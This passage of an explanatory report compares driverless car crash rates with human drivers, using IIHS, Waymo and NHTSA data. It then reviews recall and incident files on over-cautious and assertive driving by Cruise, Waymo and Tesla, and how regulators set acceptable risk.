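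The threshold doesn't explain the whole contrast. Without it, Teoh and colleagues counted 372 crashes of all types for Waymo's driverless cars, or about 7.4 per million miles. That is lower than the rate Goodall found for rear-struck crashes alone among Waymo's test cars, which was 10.4 per million miles. Waymo's rate of light bumps therefore seems to have fallen too, although the later cars drove in different cities and had no test driver who might take over just before a crash.

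### How a high share can go with a low rate

Being hit from behind made up 73% of the crashes in Goodall's records that happened in automated mode. This sounds like evidence that the cars drove badly, but a share depends on how many other crashes there are:

share of rear-struck crashes = rear-struck rate / total crash rate

In the IIHS study, rear-struck crashes between two vehicles made up 20% of Waymo's total (0.26 / 1.28) and 11% of the human total (0.43 / 4.06). Waymo's share was nearly twice as high even though its rate was 40% lower, because its rate of other crashes was even further below the human rate. A vehicle that rarely makes mistakes would be expected to show this pattern, since a planner has more control over what its own car hits than over what hits it.

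The same arithmetic limits what researchers can learn from operators that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators that report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and compares them with a national sample of crashes reported to the police. Most of the analysis is restricted to driverless vehicles.

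Among rear-end crashes that met a severity threshold, Jang found about 12 in which the automated vehicle hit another vehicle for every 100 in which another vehicle hit it. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because each crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. The imbalance could mean that automated vehicles rarely hit others or that others hit them unusually often. We need mileage to distinguish between these explanations, and for Waymo the IIHS rates point to the first.

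### Turning and crossing

The junction problem from earlier sections most closely matches what Jang calls turn-across-path crashes, such as those in which a car turns left in front of an oncoming one. These made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes. The driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash and weighted the human data.

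A language model classified the crashes by type from the operators' descriptions. Jang could not directly check its accuracy for this type of crash, but calculated that the model would have had to miss more than half of them for the true shares to be equal. A cruder check using recorded vehicle movements found a difference in the same direction in most comparisons, but not all.

An older result seems to conflict with this. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. According to Jang, it found automated vehicles less likely to have an accident in most matched situations but 1.98 times as likely when turning. The data mixed driverless cars with cars in which a person was responsible for driving. Both groups also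 consisted only of accidents, so a test fleet that turned more often than ordinary drivers could produce the same result.

Jang's figures also contain a possible sign of hesitation. When two vehicles travelling straight on crossing roads collided, the automated vehicle was stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. When one vehicle turned into the path of another, the figures were 42% and 5%. Some automated vehicles may have stopped partway through a junction and blocked someone's path. Others may have detected the danger and stopped before being hit, which would be good driving. In rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%), unlike in Goodall's less severe crashes.

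### Waymo's latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes the number of crashes they had and an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals in the first three rows below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
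|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

The intersection figure is the most encouraging one for go-or-wait decisions. But it doesn't measure how well the planner judges gaps, because a fleet can also avoid intersection crashes by choosing routes with fewer difficult turns.

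Front-to-rear crashes fell least among the types for which Waymo reports a significant change. They account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human total. Waymo's summary doesn't separate crashes in which its car hit another vehicle from those in which its car was hit, so the split can only be estimated roughly. Human drivers would be expected to have 169 front-to-rear crashes and to be hit from behind in about half of them, or 85. Waymo's cars had 88. If they were hit from behind as often as in the IIHS study, in 13 of 15 crashes, that would make about 76. If they were hit from behind in all 88, the number would be slightly higher than for human drivers.

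On this estimate, Waymo cars are hit from behind in injury crashes about as often as human-driven cars. Most of the 48% reduction would then come from Waymo cars rarely hitting the vehicle in front. Hesitation could still be causing some crashes. An attentive driver who seldom brakes late might be hit from behind less often than average, and awkward stops could be cancelling out that advantage.

### Objections to the comparisons

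**Waymo's miles may not be comparable to human drivers' miles.** Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes.

Waymo replies that it adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and that busier districts generally have higher crash rates. It hasn't been able to adjust for time of day. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets, while theirs also covers Oakland and other surrounding places. Even against the lower baseline, Waymo's injury crash rate was about 76% lower,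 but that figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because there are fewer people to hurt in a crash. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang estimates that unoccupied vehicles explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

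US law requires operators to report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, so IIHS relied on mileage that Waymo published voluntarily. The main result, that Waymo's total crash rate is lower than the human one, would disappear only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. The rear-struck result is more sensitive to a mileage error, since the rates would be equal at about 30 million miles.

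Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible data on claims and repair costs. Waymo cites a study of its own insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The study counted claims against Waymo, so it can't settle whether caution gets cars hit from behind, because when another driver runs into a stationary car, the claim usually goes to that driver's insurer.

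**Very serious crashes are rare.** Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. That rate implies only about one fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, so the absence of any was uninformative. Over 271 million miles, it implies about six, but Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, with about 3 crashes where 58 were expected.

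**Other operators may do worse.** *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Teoh and colleagues say their results may not apply to other companies or to cities that Waymo enters later. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the current reporting system could not monitor a large expansion.

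Early figures for a new city can be unreliable. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. After 21 million miles, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than it would expect from human drivers.

### What a change of driving style would reveal

All of these studies compare a whole driving system with human drivers, so they don't isolate the effect of the planner's attitude to risk. The systems also differ from people in their sensors, reaction time, route choice and freedom from drink and fatigue. A low crash rate could come from a risk-neutral planner with a high collision penalty, a planner that minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), or fixed safety rules.

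The counts also leave out some harm that hesitation could cause. Waymo includes a crash in its comparison only if something touched its vehicle. If a Waymo car stops without warning and the driver behind it brakes in time, but a third driver hits that second car, the crash isn't counted. Police records likewise don't count such a crash against a human driver whose car wasn't touched, so the omission matters only if automated vehicles cause more of these crashes than human drivers do.

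Comparing the same fleet before and after a change in driving style would be more informative. Waymo made its cars more assertive in late 2025, but the IIHS data end in December 2024, and Waymo's own totals combine all its software versions. The fleet had covered 127 million miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). More than half of the current total has therefore been driven since then.

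eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports an analysis of nearly 100 million miles up to mid-2025, which found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The cumulative reduction was 82% at 271 million miles, so if the human baseline stayed the same, the reduction over the later miles was about 83%. This rough comparison shows no sign of a rise in injury crashes after the change, although Waymo also entered new areas and updated its software during this period.

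Rear-end crashes show a similar pattern over a shorter time. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had counted 73 front-to-rear injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, or 0.33 per million miles. By the end of June it had counted 88, so 15 happened in the 50.7 million miles driven from April to June, or 0.30 per million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate in those three months could have been from about half to one and a half times the earlier rate. The earlier period also includes several months of the more assertive driving style, which would hide part of any effect.

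Researchers could draw a better comparison between crashes in the same cities before and after the change. They would also need to separate crashes in which a Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which it was stationary or slowing down ahead of one. The release notes for Waymo's (2025) data link to earlier versions, and the crash files identify individual reports to NHTSA, so much of the material for such a test is already public.

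## Reported incidents of over-cautious and assertive driving

Unlike crash rates, incident files can sometimes show why a particular car braked, froze or pulled out, because a company that recalls its software in the United States has to describe the defect to the regulator, NHTSA. These files are good evidence that a failure can happen and roughly how, but poor evidence of how often, since cases come to light when someone crashes, films the incident or complains, and few files record how many times the software handled the same situation well. The explanation also usually comes from the company whose software failed, and it rarely includes a test of whether a different attitude to risk would have prevented the incident.

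### A left turn that stopped halfway

One crash closely matches the junction example. On 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. Another car approached in the opposite right-turn lane at about 40 mph, 15 mph over the limit according to NBC New York. Gizmodo Australia reports that a safety feature called the "reflexive planner" predicted that this car would turn right and hit the Cruise car, so the Cruise car braked hard. The other driver went straight on instead, and the two cars collided, causing minor injuries.

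Cruise told NHTSA that its software had picked the one of two risk scenarios with the least potential for a serious collision at the time. The police put most of the fault on the other driver for speeding in a lane reserved for turning, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072*. Cruise changed the software in July 2022 and formally recalled it in 80 vehicles that September.

Braking in this incident was the cautious choice only if one prediction about another driver was correct. A more risk-averse planner might not have done better, because the software had already rated braking as the safer option. If it assigned almost no probability to a driver going straight on from a turning lane, that outcome would have had little effect on a criterion such as CVaR.

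The Washington Times (2022) reports that the software had successfully made 123,560 unprotected left turns before this crash, a count that is not usually available. With one crash in that many turns, the true crash rate could be anywhere between about one in 22,000 turns and one in five million.

### Cruise's hard braking and immobilised cars

Six months later, NHTSA began investigating Cruise for braking too hard and for cars that stopped and didn't move again. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened the case, describes three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind, and was then hit by that road user. All three cars had a person inside supervising.

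Braking for someone behind is strange, since it makes a collision more likely. Qu and colleagues' collision predictor would also miss this danger.

By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024, it had data on 7,632 hard-braking events and had concluded that Cruise cars contributed to ten crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the 7,632 events met thresholds such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the total is not a count of mistakes.

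Cruise's recall gave three possible causes of unexpected braking:

- The software wrongly predicted the path of someone following closely.
- The sensors became less precise when someone was very close.
- The software reacted wrongly to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the follower.

Only the first of the three concerns uncertainty about what other people will do, and NHTSA's summary doesn't divide the ten crashes among them. NHTSA closed the case after Cruise updated its software and presented data showing fewer hard-braking incidents.

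None of the immobilised-car cases that NHTSA reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, and the agency judged that the danger depended heavily on where the car stopped and how visible it was. The stops could still have delayed help for people who needed it. NHTSA had listed obstruction of emergency vehicles among the hazards in 2022, and the City and County of San Francisco (2023) complained to the agency about driverless cars that failed to yield to emergency responders. The city argued that crash rates "do not capture the whole safety story".

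In October 2023, NHTSA also investigated whether Cruise's cars had the opposite problem, too little caution around pedestrians, after two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. It closed the case after a recall that addressed how the cars moved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so it is impossible to know whether the braking fix would have lasted.

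### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited at intersections for a response.

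Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops during San Francisco's December power outage, according to data the company gave California's regulator. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. The Voice of San Francisco adds that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area, so each stopped about twice on average. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars.

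Waymo also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five crossings, although some cars may have stopped elsewhere, such as behind another stalled car.

Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of an intersection and forced others to swerve around them. SFCTA counts at least three that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. A dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

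It is fairly clear that the cars waited because of a rule about when to ask for help and a shortage of people to answer, not because a planner misjudged whether another driver would yield. When the city held a hearing in March 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for roughly 3,000 cars nationwide. A car whose planner used a different risk criterion would have waited just as long if it still needed the answer.

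The case exposes a weakness in how planners account for delay. Bernhard and colleagues' rewards count only the vehicle's own lost time, at the same rate wherever it waits, even though blocking an ambulance for two minutes is much worse than waiting two minutes at an empty junction. The argument for averaging over a fleet also depended on cases being independent, but a single power cut made hundreds of cars hesitate together. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

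Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic. Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says in iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

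Driverless cars can also block ambulances when there is no power cut. KQED reports that a Waymo car obstructed one responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, the day before the hearing, but doesn't explain why the car was in the way. It is hard to say how common this is. Waymo at first refused to disclose its San Francisco count, calling it a trade secret. According to SFCTA, a bill in Congress, the AV Safety Data Act, would make companies publish their driverless mileage, unplanned stops and blocked emergency vehicles.

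### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at the company, quoted in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Ludwick said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, when a delivery truck blocks a lane, the law forbids both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic. A Waymo car will now cross the line to get round the truck, as most people would.

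People in San Francisco had noticed a difference in how Waymo cars drove. Bindley describes the cars changing lanes in a tunnel, moving off at a four-way stop alongside the next car instead of waiting their turn, and changing lanes without signalling. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, said a car began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front end. In nearby San Bruno, two police officers watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over.

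These accounts mix assertive driving, such as moving off promptly once a pedestrian is clear, with behaviour such as an illegal U-turn, which could just as well be a failure to read a sign. Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual incidents, so it is impossible to tell which of them the new tuning caused. One resident had heard from a friend that the cars roll through stop signs, but Waymo denies that they are meant to.

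Critics doubt that the software can tell when bending a rule is safe. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident who admits to rolling through stop signs when it is safe, didn't entirely trust the cars to judge that risk. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins argues that Waymo is undermining its own case for safety, and blames the new tuning for a collision with a dog and for a car that passed a red light into a police standoff. Wilkins offers no evidence that the tuning caused either incident, and attributes red-light running to Bindley's article, which doesn't mention any. The objection still has some merit, because Waymo changed how its cars behave around people who had no say in it. However, the fleet's injury crash rate has shown no sign of rising so far.

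### Tesla's rolling stops and speed profiles

Tesla intentionally allowed a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which requires a person to supervise, to pass through all-way stops without stopping. The car could do this at up to 5.6 mph, and only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same, and the feature saved time when the software estimated that the risk was low. According to NHTSA, failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update, although it knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

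In October 2025, Tesla added a speed profile called "Mad Max", which makes the car drive faster and change lanes more often than the existing profiles do. NHTSA said that month that it was in contact with Tesla about the profile and that the human driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. The agency had just opened a separate investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas over reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Those reports predate the profile, so they are not evidence against it.

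Selectable profiles let owners decide how assertively their car drives, but other road users share the risk and have no say in the choice.

NHTSA also investigated drivers' complaints that their Teslas slowed suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead to justify it. It closed the investigation, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but noted that this wasn't a finding that no defect existed.

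### Waymo cars that passed school buses

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, one stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, near children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

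In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to a software release that reached most of its fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo says the cars had long had a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. This explanation is more specific than the assertive tuning described in Bindley's article, which appeared in the same month as the recall.

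The recall report therefore links the failure to predictions about others, though not to doubt about whether another driver would yield. It doesn't mention assertive tuning, and neither does NHTSA's opening summary or the preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The feature and the tuning both aim to avoid obstructing traffic, but this similarity isn't evidence of a common cause. Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems and knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

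Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA is still gathering information.

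Most of the incidents came after the fix, so it did not eliminate the behaviour, but incidents may have become less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix, and about 50 weeks passed between the fix and the query. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly number would have fallen by roughly three-quarters, or somewhat less if school holidays are excluded. The real percentage isn't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

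At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026:

1. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils.
2. It asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No".
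4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

In this incident, the software took the cautious option of stopping and requesting human input, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents, including one on 25 March in which, according to Audacy, a Waymo car passed a bus.

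### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

After updating the software, Waymo said it believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true, but a car could pass fewer stopped buses than people do and still break the law each time it passes one.

Developers set the standard of caution through their rewards, safety rules and software releases, and American regulators mostly respond afterwards. NHTSA does not tell companies what collision probability to accept at a junction, and the questions it investigates are much less precise than the criteria used in planning research. For example, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate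 caution" given the time and place.

A company can also reduce risk by not driving in certain conditions. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In an email citing 19 documented incidents, NHTSA asked whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused, and asks what criteria should decide when a company must stop operating after its software is known to be breaking the rules of the road.

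In 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also tightened its weather limits because its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, according to another NHTSA notice. Both notices listed the permanent fix as still under development. These temporary restrictions limit where and when the whole fleet can drive, but they don't depend on the software recognising the danger.

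When Bindley wrote, police in California couldn't cite a car with no driver. A state law, AB 1777, lets them issue a notice of noncompliance to the company from July 2026, and requires operators to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Some kinds of hesitation, as well as rule-breaking, therefore become a legal matter, but the company still chooses its risk criterion.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard in advance by requiring the government to issue safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or distracted. Meeting it doesn't always mean waiting, since British driving examiners mark learners down for undue hesitation.

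The phrase doesn't translate into a value of α or a limit on collision probability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers in their safety rules, and the Act leaves that kind of detail to the principles and to the authorities that approve each vehicle. In June 2025, the British government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.
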